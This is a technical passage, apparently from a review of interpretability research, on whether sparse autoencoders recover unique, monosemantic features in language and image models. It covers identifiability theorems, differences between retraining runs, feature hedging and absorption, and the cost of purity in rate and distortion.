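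Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and checked whether a small fixed group of latents, one for each dimension of a curve's subspace, could reconstruct the curve. None of the SAEs achieved this, and they instead spread each curve over a larger, partly redundant set of latents. On the curve for calendar years, some latents fired for years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade.

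Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail here. Two latents along the axes of a circle have a cosine of zero, although together they span its plane. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire together. With sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, they fitted the probability of each pattern as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

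a formula that physicists know as the Ising model. The h terms account for how often each latent fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents directly favor or exclude each other. Latents that jointly span a curve have positive J. The twelve latents on the circle would have negative J, because only one can be active at a time. A strong value of either sign is a reason to put two latents in the same group.

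On artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles and spheres, the method recovered the groups and their geometry. In a small test on Llama, with three latents each for colors, days and temperature, both J and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three concepts clearly, but similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and a previously unknown one for how imprecise a scientific measurement is. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how many groups the method misses. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because latents that take part in several concepts blur the statistics.

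Dalili and Mahdavi designed a modified SAE, called SASA, in which each unit is a group of six directions and the sparsity limit applies to groups. In Mistral 7B, the 12 latents that contributed most to representing months in an ordinary SAE corresponded to 2 groups in SASA, one of which contained the full circle of months.

They also compared SASA with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2, using ten families of concepts such as weekdays, countries and colors. A classifier using one SASA group could tell which member of a family was present 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. SASA also showed less absorption. But replacing the real activations with SASA's reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions slightly more than using ordinary SAEs' reconstructions, and written descriptions predicted a SASA unit's activity less well (83.2%, compared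 with 86.3% to 88.4% for ordinary SAEs).

Most of these families are sets of discrete items, so the gains are only indirect evidence about continuous quantities. Larger units also make monosemanticity harder to judge. For example, one GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which could count as four concepts or as one, calendar time.

Another reason to prefer groups is that the boundaries between latents may be arbitrary. If all angles are equally common, rotating all twelve directions by 10° leaves the loss unchanged, so two training runs could divide the same circle differently and do equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this explains some of the differences between runs. The character-count latents were much more consistent, with similar ranges in dictionaries of three different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues think the start of the line gives these latents a fixed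 point, which a circle doesn't have. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and gives conditions under which those patches are nearly unique.

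## When the separated features are unique

Latents are identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling. Latents that divide a circle at arbitrary angles are not identifiable. Dense factors are generally not identifiable from the data alone. Sparse features can be, but the conditions are hard to check in a real network.

### The same pictures from different factors

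Suppose that a program draws pictures from two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ both have variance 1, and their covariance is zero. Because they are jointly normal, they are independent, so the pair (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and draw the same pictures with the same probabilities. We can't work out which program drew the pictures, however many we collect. Yet a code with one latent for z₁ and one for z₂ is disentangled with respect to the first program's factors and entangled with respect to the second's.

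This also happens with distributions that, unlike the normal distribution, do not look the same from every angle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. For any vector z of such factors, infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though each component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere.

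The proof constructs f by reducing the general case to the normal one. It first replaces each factor's value with its percentile, then replaces that percentile with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. Next, it applies a rotation that mixes all the variables. Finally, it reverses the first two replacements, which restores each variable's original distribution. For example, suppose a shape's horizontal and vertical positions both vary evenly between 0 and 1. A shape at (0.9, 0.5) has the normal values (1.28, 0). The rotation above turns these into (0.91, −0.91), and converting back gives the new description (0.82, 0.18). If the shape moves only horizontally, to 0.1, both numbers in the new description change, giving (0.18, 0.82).

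An unsupervised method learns only from the pictures, so its code must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two descriptions. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling in practice requires assumptions about the model, so that training settles on a particular solution, and assumptions about the data, so that this solution matches the real factors. The diagonal noise in a β-VAE is an assumption about the model, but whether the axes it favors are the real factors depends on the data.

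The theorem also allows decoders of any complexity. But if the observations are only a linear mixture of independent factors, a classical method, independent component analysis, can recover the factors as long as they are not normally distributed. This exception is important for sparse features because their distributions are far from normal and researchers assume the network adds them together.

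### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods available at the time. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE, on seven image datasets, with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. That makes 12,600 models, all with ten latents and the same architecture. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

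The random seed and the regularization strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team also found no reliable way to pick the good models without knowing the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on other data. The theorem suggests as much, since a model can fit the data well without separating the factors well. The more disentangled models also didn't seem to need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

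Most of the methods succeeded in making the noisy, sampled latents more independent. But researchers usually use the means instead of the samples, and for most of the methods the means became more correlated as regularization got stronger.

These experiments tested small models on simple pictures, so they are weak evidence of how well current methods perform. But in 2026, Rasal and colleagues found the same variation between seeds in diffusion autoencoders.

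### Three lines in a plane

Suppose three features have directions in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°, and exactly one is active on each input, with a positive or negative strength. The activation vectors then lie on three lines through the origin, so a plot of them shows the directions. No other three directions would let us rebuild every vector from a single active latent. The data therefore determine the dictionary without labels, even though it has more directions than the plane has dimensions.

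If two features are active at a time, this uniqueness disappears. Any two of the directions span the plane, so the vectors fill it, and most of them have three codes, one for each pair of directions. The dictionary is no longer unique either, because any other directions that aren't all parallel would also allow exact reconstruction from two active latents. The vectors may still be denser in some places than others, which could help identify the original directions, but sparsity alone is no longer enough.

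Mathematicians describe the difference using the spark of a dictionary. The directions in a dictionary are also called atoms, and the spark is the size of the smallest group of atoms that is linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero with some weights that are not all zero. In the example, no two directions are parallel, but the direction at 0° equals the one at 60° minus the one at 120°. The spark is therefore 3. If

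spark > 2k,

no vector can have two different codes with at most k active latents each. To see why, suppose that z and z′ were two such codes for the same vector. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the corresponding atoms, weighted by those entries, would add up to zero. At most 2k atoms would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition. In the plane, the condition holds for k = 1, since 3 is greater than 2, but k = 2 would require a spark of at least 5.

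Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1 and k can be at most m/2. Directions drawn at random reach this maximum with probability 1. For a layer of 512 neurons, codes with up to 256 active latents could therefore be unique in principle. This guarantee is limited in practice because it only rules out two codes producing exactly the same vector. Very different codes may still produce almost the same vector, and a small reconstruction error is then enough to make them indistinguishable.

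### Knowing the dictionary and having to find it

The spark argument concerns whether a vector has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. Someone training an SAE has to learn the dictionary too, and a different dictionary with different codes might describe all the data equally well. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) address this with a 2015 result by Hillar and Sommer, which extends uniqueness to learned dictionaries, except for the order and scale of their features. The result also requires the features to occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, as does the theorem that Peng and colleagues proved for atomic features.

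Even if only one dictionary is optimal, training may not find it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an algorithm that adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires. The paper proves that the algorithm recovers every feature when the data come from its statistical model, in which each activation vector is a sparse, non-negative mixture of features. The proof does not establish whether a language model's activations are generated this way.

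An SAE's encoder can also miss the right code. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified SAE with no biases and the same weights for encoding and decoding. In one example, three features with directions 120° apart have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Three such directions add up to zero, so we can subtract 0.3 from every strength without changing the vector. The sparsest non-negative code is therefore 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and no decoder could recover the true strengths. But this SAE doesn't find the sparsest code either. Its encoder takes the vector's dot product with each direction and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so the second feature is lost. The paper proves that this SAE recovers the features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active together, but that it generally fails otherwise.

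Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured how much accuracy the encoder loses on artificial data with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. A ReLU SAE learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but the strengths of its latents correlated at only 0.83 with the true strengths. When the team kept the same dictionary but searched for the best code for each input separately, the correlation rose to 0.98.

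### Why a network would add its features together

All this assumes that activation vectors are sums of feature directions. This isn't obvious, since both the process that turns objects into a picture and the network that analyzes the picture are nonlinear. Klindt and colleagues found that adding an image network's activation vectors for an elephant and a pink ball gives a vector close to the one for a picture with both. Ten further examples supported this, but adding the pictures' pixels did not work the same way.

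Their explanation draws on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. Under certain assumptions, a network that is optimal at classifying its inputs must represent the factors behind those inputs up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding could then undo the linear mixing. Because the true factors are unknown, interpretability scores could be used to check the result. Klindt and colleagues acknowledged a gap in this argument, which is that the theorem assumes the network has as many dimensions as there are factors, whereas superposition occurs when it has fewer.

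*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) partly closes this gap. In its setup, n factors z produce an input through an unknown invertible function. The network turns the input into m activations h(z), and a linear readout predicts a label from them. The true label probabilities are a softmax of W\*z, where W\* is a fixed matrix and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The rank of W\*, written n′, is the number of independent combinations of factors that the label depends on. Locatello and colleagues' theorem about unlabelled data does not apply here because the network trains on labels.

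This process has two versions. In the generative version, the label comes first, as when someone decides to draw a 7 and then draws it. The factors are non-negative, each has an exponential distribution that depends on the label, and n′ equals n. In the discriminative version, the factors come first, as when someone labels an existing photograph. The label depends on the factors only through A\*z, a compressed summary of n′ numbers, where n′ can be smaller than n.

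If m is at least n′, every optimally trained network satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where A is a matrix and the readout ignores ν(z). A network with this many dimensions can match the true label probabilities exactly. For any two labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is linear in z in the true process and linear in h in the network. Setting the two equal for every pair of labels forces the part of h that the readout uses to be linear in z.

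If m is smaller than n′, the best encoder is generally not linear in the factors. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8 and layers of 2 to 10 dimensions. Below 8 dimensions, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one for all three factor distributions they tried. With 8 or more, both encoders were nearly perfect.

### Two ways to recover single factors

Even when the factors can be recovered linearly, every neuron may still mix all of them. Zhou and Klindt prove that, in the generative setting, each neuron represents exactly one factor, up to scale, if the network has exactly as many neurons as factors, its activations cannot be negative, and it minimizes energy, defined as the average squared activation. The total variance within classes is held fixed so that the network can't reduce its energy simply by shrinking all its activations.

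For example, suppose a neuron computes az₁ + bz₂, where both factors have exponential distributions with mean 1, and therefore variance 1. The output can never be negative, so neither can a or b. This excludes the 45-degree rotation, because z₂ − z₁ is sometimes negative. If we fix the neuron's variance, a² + b², at 1, its energy is the variance plus the squared mean, or 1 + (a + b)². This equals 2 for a neuron that represents only one factor and 3 for an equal mixture.

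In simulations, networks with a ReLU output learned one factor per neuron when the factors were sparse and non-negative, although slowly. Without the ReLU, or with factors spread over a sphere, neurons still responded to mixtures of factors, even though the factors could be recovered linearly with nearly perfect accuracy. Moderate violations of several other assumptions did little harm, but allowing factors to be negative made neurons much less specific to single factors.

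In the discriminative setting, the factors may be recoverable even if the neurons stay polysemantic. This requires that m is at least n′, that at most k factors are nonzero at once, and that A\* has a spark greater than 2k. An optimal network's matrix A has the same null space as A\*, so it also has the same spark. The part of the activation vector that the readout uses therefore has only one code with at most k active factors.

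The number of dimensions m can thus be smaller than the number of factors n, but not smaller than n′. For example, if there are 1,000 factors and the label depends on 100 combinations of them, a layer with 100 dimensions is enough, and up to 50 factors can be active at once. With 99 dimensions, the guarantee no longer holds.

This result is narrow because the compression is already present in how the labels depend on the factors. The toy model of superposition, whose task depended on every feature separately, corresponds to m < n′, where Zhou and Klindt have no recovery guarantee. Their proof that linear encoders fail when m < n′ doesn't quite apply to the toy model either, because the proof assumes that the factors fill a solid region of their space, and strictly sparse factors don't. So the case most relevant to superposition still seems to be open.

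In the simulations, a supervised sparse decoder recovered the factors almost perfectly at every level of sparsity tested. Learning the dictionary from the activations alone was much harder. The average correlation with the true factors was about 0.86 when each input had one active factor, and notably lower when inputs had more.

Zhou and Klindt looked for signs of such recovery in real systems, where the true factors are unknown. If two networks recover the same factors, the most interpretable neurons in one should have close matches in the other. This pattern appeared in all twelve comparisons among four image networks and was weaker among three language models. In comparisons between two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Even the clear results are indirect evidence, because neurons that respond to common, conspicuous properties might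 be both easier to interpret and easier to match.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues ask whether retraining an SAE gives the same result, and set aside the question of true factors. They define identifiability as agreement between independently trained SAEs, up to the order and sign of the latents. Both the dictionary and the codes must agree, and they prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

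Four atoms in a plane are enough for a counterexample to uniqueness. Two are the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other two lie between them, for instance at (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also 0.745 times the sum of the other two. Two encoders could therefore use the same dictionary and reconstruct every input equally well, yet have no active latents in common for (1, 1). An L1 penalty would be lower for the second code, whose coefficients sum to 1.49 instead of 2, but the loss of a TopK SAE is the same for both.

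To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues use a condition from compressed sensing called restricted isometry:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary, z is any sparse code and δ is a small number. The condition requires the vector that a code produces to be about as long as the code, so the atoms in any small set must be nearly at right angles to one another. In the example, the difference between the two codes is a vector of four numbers with a length of about 1.76, but it produces the zero vector, so the condition fails. Unlike the spark condition, this one also prevents clearly different sparse codes from producing almost the same vector.

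Nobody can check this condition for every combination of atoms, since there are roughly 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for the latents that are active on either of two inputs from the data. If two SAEs meet this approximate condition and reconstruct accurately, and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries and codes must nearly match, and the mismatch goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

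After the paper was accepted, the team began formalizing the proofs in Lean with help from an AI model and found that their original assumption about variety was too weak. It required strengths to vary among inputs that share a set of active latents in one SAE, but the proof requires them to vary among inputs that also share a set in the other SAE. The team repaired the proof with a slightly stronger assumption, that the strengths fill a region with nonzero volume.

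They then changed the TopK SAE in three stages. First they allowed negative strengths, so that one latent can replace two with opposite directions. Next they added a penalty for violating the isometry condition. Finally they added an encoder that refines its code over five steps. They tested each version on artificial data, on the language model Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2. For two runs, the overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either.

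| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia | Overlap, DINOv2 | Cosine of matched directions, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia illustrates the theorem. Matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap was 0.40, meaning that only about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same in both runs. Allowing negative strengths raised the number of shared latents to about 31. Adding the isometry penalty then reduced it to about 28 on Pythia, although the penalty helped on DINOv2. The five-step encoder made the codes almost perfectly stable on artificial data but less stable than plain TopK on both real models, even though it had the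 lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining difficulty is mostly optimization.

Allowing negative strengths may also make latents harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues keep strengths non-negative because the opposite of a feature's direction often stands for something different, or even contradictory. A latent that can have positive or negative strengths could therefore be stable without being monosemantic.

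### Retraining on real models

Training the same SAE twice gives the most direct evidence about whether its features are unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE.

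ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This may be because the L1 penalty can break ties between codes that reconstruct equally well, as the four-atom example suggests. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a universal list of the features the model uses.

More training data might reduce the disagreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They matched latents one to one, first by encoder weights and then by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were above 0.7.

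For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 41.1% and then 47.3%. With much less data, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAEs, so it gives little indication of whether individual features have settled.

The looser test, which requires both methods to pick the same partner, gave much higher figures, starting at 67% for BatchTopK with 5 million tokens. But partners that differ in direction can also differ in meaning. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparative words, such as those before "than".

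It isn't clear how high these percentages could go, because the study does not report how well two independent 500-million-token SAEs would match each other. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents also had the same index number in both SAEs. This would be unlikely if the runs were independent, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

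Ghosh and colleagues also give conditions that would guarantee a match with unlimited data. The SAEs would need the same objective, training would have to find its optimum, and that optimum would have to be unique up to reordering. More data helps to estimate the objective accurately, but it doesn't determine which dictionary an SAE learns when several are equally good.

Some of the disagreement may matter less than it appears to. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in reproducible subspaces. As with the circle, researchers could then trust the subspace without trusting the individual latents.

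### Agreement is not the same as being right

Two SAEs that disagree can both be partly right, since each may have found a different part of a longer list of features. SAEs can also agree without being right. PCA gives the same directions each time it is run on the same data, apart from ties and signs, but those directions need not match any factor. Feature absorption could also recur across SAEs. If the lowest loss requires the "starts with S" latent to stay inactive on the word "short", that latent will fail to activate on "short" in every well-trained SAE.

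On artificial data, where the true features are known, agreement between runs is still a good sign that an SAE has recovered them. Choi and colleagues tested several kinds of SAE in 16 settings that differed in the number of features and in how much the features varied in frequency. Across methods and settings, agreement correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and at 0.99 with recovery of the true strengths. They caution that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery. The artificial data were also sparse sums of fixed directions, and it is uncertain whether real networks' activations have that structure.

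Recovery depended heavily on the setting. When all features were equally common, the directions a TopK SAE found had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones if there were 3,072 features, but only 0.18 if there were 12,288. This may explain why some earlier studies reported that SAEs recover artificial features well and others reported that they fail. Nobody knows which of these settings is closest to a real language model.

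Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best code for each input. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On two image models and two small language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84. This is 17.6% higher than the average of six other methods but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The codes improved more, by 13.3% over the best alternative. The search makes training slower, and the team has not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

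Making latents more consistent between runs did not settle how finely to divide a concept. In the image model CLIP, a ReLU SAE had a broad latent for beer-related objects, while ConSDL had five similar latents for narrower features, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. With a dictionary four times larger and more active latents allowed, the ReLU SAE kept an almost identical latent for golden retrievers, with a cosine of 0.99 to the original. ConSDL's retriever latent instead corresponded to six latents for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. ConSDL's latents agree more between runs, but that agreement cannot determine whether CLIP represents a golden retriever as one feature or six.

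## Why efficient codes mix concepts, and what purity costs

Even if training returned the same dictionary every time, its latents could still mix concepts, because mixing often lowers the loss. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) worked out what an SAE has to give up to avoid mixing concepts.

### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

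They describe an SAE with three numbers. The rate R is the average number of active latents per input, and the distortion D is the average squared error of the reconstruction. The third number, polysemanticity, compares the latents with the true concept directions, so researchers can compute it only for artificial data. If cᵢₗ is the cosine between latent i and concept l, and there are m latents, then

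P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cᵢₗ²).

A latent that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to the sum. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of ½ with each, so it adds 0.5. Duplicate latents and missing concepts do not raise P, which is 0 even when every latent in the dictionary points along the same concept. A low value therefore means that the latents are monosemantic, but the code may still not be disentangled in the stricter sense.

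The monotonicity theorem concerns the lowest rate achievable by SAEs with distortion at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀. Lowering P₀ removes candidates and adds none, so the lowest rate can't fall. For the same reason, the lowest distortion at a given rate can't fall either. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data or the SAE, but it has almost no content, since the same argument works with any other property in place of P. It shows that greater purity can't make the best code more efficient, but it doesn't establish that purity makes the code less efficient, and Mencattini and colleagues accept that for some data there is no loss.

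To calculate the cost, they add assumptions. Concept directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and every concept that is present has strength 1. Each latent stands for a plain sum of concepts, with no partial or negative amounts. For a monosemantic code with at most one latent per concept, which never reports a concept that is absent, it follows that

D + R = E‖c‖₀,

where the right-hand side is the average number of concepts present in an input. The reason is simple. Each concept that is present either activates its latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or goes missing, which adds 1 to the distortion.

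If the SAE also has no biases, the loss for mixed codes can be counted in a similar way, as the average number of concepts on which the input and the reconstruction disagree.

### Salt, pepper and lemon

Suppose there are three concepts, i, j and k, such as mentions of salt, pepper and lemon in a recipe. The SAE has two latents, which can both be active, and it uses the best available reconstruction for each input. The last four columns of the table give the number of concepts each dictionary reconstructs incorrectly.

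| Concepts present | Probability | {i+j, k} | {i, j} | {j, k} | {i, k} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| j | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| k | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| i and j | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i and k | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| j and k | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Weighting the errors by their probabilities gives these losses:

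- {i+j, k}: 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15
- {i, j}: 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30
- {j, k}: 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.40
- {i, k}: 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.45

The mixed dictionary has half the loss of the best pure one. It also uses fewer active latents per input, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.85 for {i, j}. D and R add up to 1.15 for each pure dictionary, as the identity requires, but to only 0.80 for the mixed one. The mixed dictionary's polysemanticity is 0.25 because one of its two latents is an equal mixture.

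Mencattini and colleagues give a general condition for {i+j, k} to beat {j, k}. The probability that i and j occur together, with or without k, must exceed the probability that j occurs without i. Here those probabilities are 0.35 and 0.10.

Allowing only all-or-nothing strengths makes the advantage of mixing look smaller than it is. If the "salt and pepper" latent could fire at half strength when only one of the two is present, the squared error in those cases would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the mixed dictionary's loss would be 0.075. Graded strengths would not help the pure dictionaries, because none of their latents points even partly toward the concept they miss.

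With a third latent, a pure dictionary could reconstruct every recipe perfectly, at a rate of 1.15. To match the mixed dictionary's loss of 0.15, it would still need a rate of 1.00. Mencattini and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles. Penalizing polysemanticity made the latents purer, but it increased either the error or the number of active latents.

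### Too few latents

The recipe SAE mixes concepts because it has two latents for three concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this shortage of latents in trained SAEs, starting with a single latent and two perpendicular features. Feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs, and feature 2 was present in a fifth of those inputs and no others.

Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1, but it also learned some of feature 2, at about a quarter of the weight of feature 1. This mixing reduces the average reconstruction error. If the latent reconstructs feature 1 alone, it misses feature 2 in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it always adds 0.2 of feature 2, it has some error every time it fires, but the average squared error falls to 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging.

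When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of feature 2. Similarly, a language model's latent for French poetry might contain a little "not Harry Potter". A stronger L1 penalty removed hedging only when the features were mildly positively correlated. Adding a second latent removed it whether the correlation was positive or negative. But when one feature occurs only with the other, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

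| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | The sparsity penalty | The reconstruction error |
| Which features it affects | A general feature and a more specific one | Any correlated features |
| Effect of adding latents | Gets worse | Gets better |
| Where it shows | Differently in encoder and decoder | Alike in encoder and decoder |

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new latents take over features that the old ones had mixed in. One new latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted even with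 65,536.

Matryoshka SAEs are vulnerable to hedging because their inner parts are in effect narrow SAEs. For features in a hierarchy, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore weighted the nested losses so that the two errors would roughly cancel. This worked almost perfectly in a toy model with three equally common specific features, but no single weight suited all three when their frequencies were 2%, 20% and 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each inner part about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs.

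### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations. Each input contained 11 features on average. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents recovered all the features. With 18 active, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. With 5 active, every latent was a mixture.

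The SAE with 5 active latents nevertheless had a lower reconstruction error than the true dictionary under the same limit (2.73 compared with 4.88). Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, so here they would have chosen this SAE over the true dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that an SAE can reduce its squared error by moving away from the true dictionary, even if training starts there. Suppose we tilt latent i toward feature j by an amount ε. On inputs where latent i fires and feature j is present but left out by the sparsity limit, the squared error falls by about 2εmᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On other inputs the tilt can add error, but only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt reduces the total error. In an experiment with five features, two of them active on average, a limit of 1.8 was enough to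 pull an SAE away from the correct solution.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a language model. As a rough guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the cosine similarity between latents' directions, which is higher when the latents have picked up bits of the same features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Classifiers that could use only a few latents also worked best when around 200 were active. Most of the published SAEs they surveyed have fewer than 100 active latents.

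If this estimate is right, many published latents are less pure than they could be because the limit on active latents was set too low. The estimate also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that general features reappear when more latents may be active. But it is imprecise, since in some models the overlap hardly changed over a wide range above 200. There may also be no single right number, because with 750 active latents, some latents in a Gemma SAE seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. Raising the limit also makes interpretation harder, since the reader has to make sense of 200 latents per token instead of 40.

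### Correlation or joint occurrence?

Chanin's two papers mostly attribute mixing to correlation between features, but Mencattini and colleagues argue that the cause is joint occurrence. Their conditions depend only on how often concepts occur together, not on whether this exceeds chance. They report that hedging can occur when correlation is zero and be absent when it is strong.

The disagreement seems to come largely from the bias. In one of the hedging experiments, feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs and feature 2 in 20%, independently. The latent learned feature 1 cleanly, and the decoder's bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, learned 0.2 of feature 2. Mencattini and colleagues assume no bias. In that case, a latent that encodes and decodes along the same direction has the lowest error when it tilts about 32 degrees toward feature 2, which reduces the error from 0.20 to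 0.169. With the bias, the untilted latent has an error of 0.16.

The bias already supplies the average amount of the missing feature, so a latent only has to correct for the difference between that average and the amount present when the latent fires. This correction depends on how the features are correlated. It is zero for independent features and negative for features that occur together less often than chance.

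The same distinction helps explain a mismatch in *Sparse but Wrong*. Its theorem about tilting assumes an SAE without biases and requires only that features occur together. Taken literally, it predicts a positive tilt whenever they do, because mᵢ and mⱼ are both positive. But in the experiments, where the SAEs had biases, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively.

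Mencattini and colleagues also assume that each latent contains all of a concept or none of it, so their theory can't account for small amounts of mixing between correlated features. For SAEs with biases, correlation is therefore probably a better guide to mixing than co-occurrence. But for rare features, the two accounts nearly agree. Two independent features that are each present on 1% of tokens would occur together on only 0.01% of them, so features this rare that often occur together are also correlated.

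### Building purity into the network

Researchers can train a network to have purer units instead of separating its features afterwards. This doesn't have to make the network less accurate if it has enough neurons for the features.

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) combines two limits on real neurons: their activity can't be negative, and it uses energy. Zhou and Klindt's proof about single-factor neurons relies on the same two limits, which can also separate dense factors. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent factors, a and b, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If one neuron's activity is a + 1 and the other's is b + 1, the added constants keep activity from going negative, and the total energy, measured as average squared activity, is 2.67. If the neurons instead represent the sum and difference of a and b, each divided by √2, those values can reach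 −√2, so the neurons need a larger constant and the energy rises to 4.67.

Both codes hold the same information, so the pure one is more efficient here. This depends on the extremes of a and b occurring together. If they never did, the mixed neurons could use smaller constants. The β-VAE also penalizes large latent values, but it allows negative ones, so it doesn't get this benefit.

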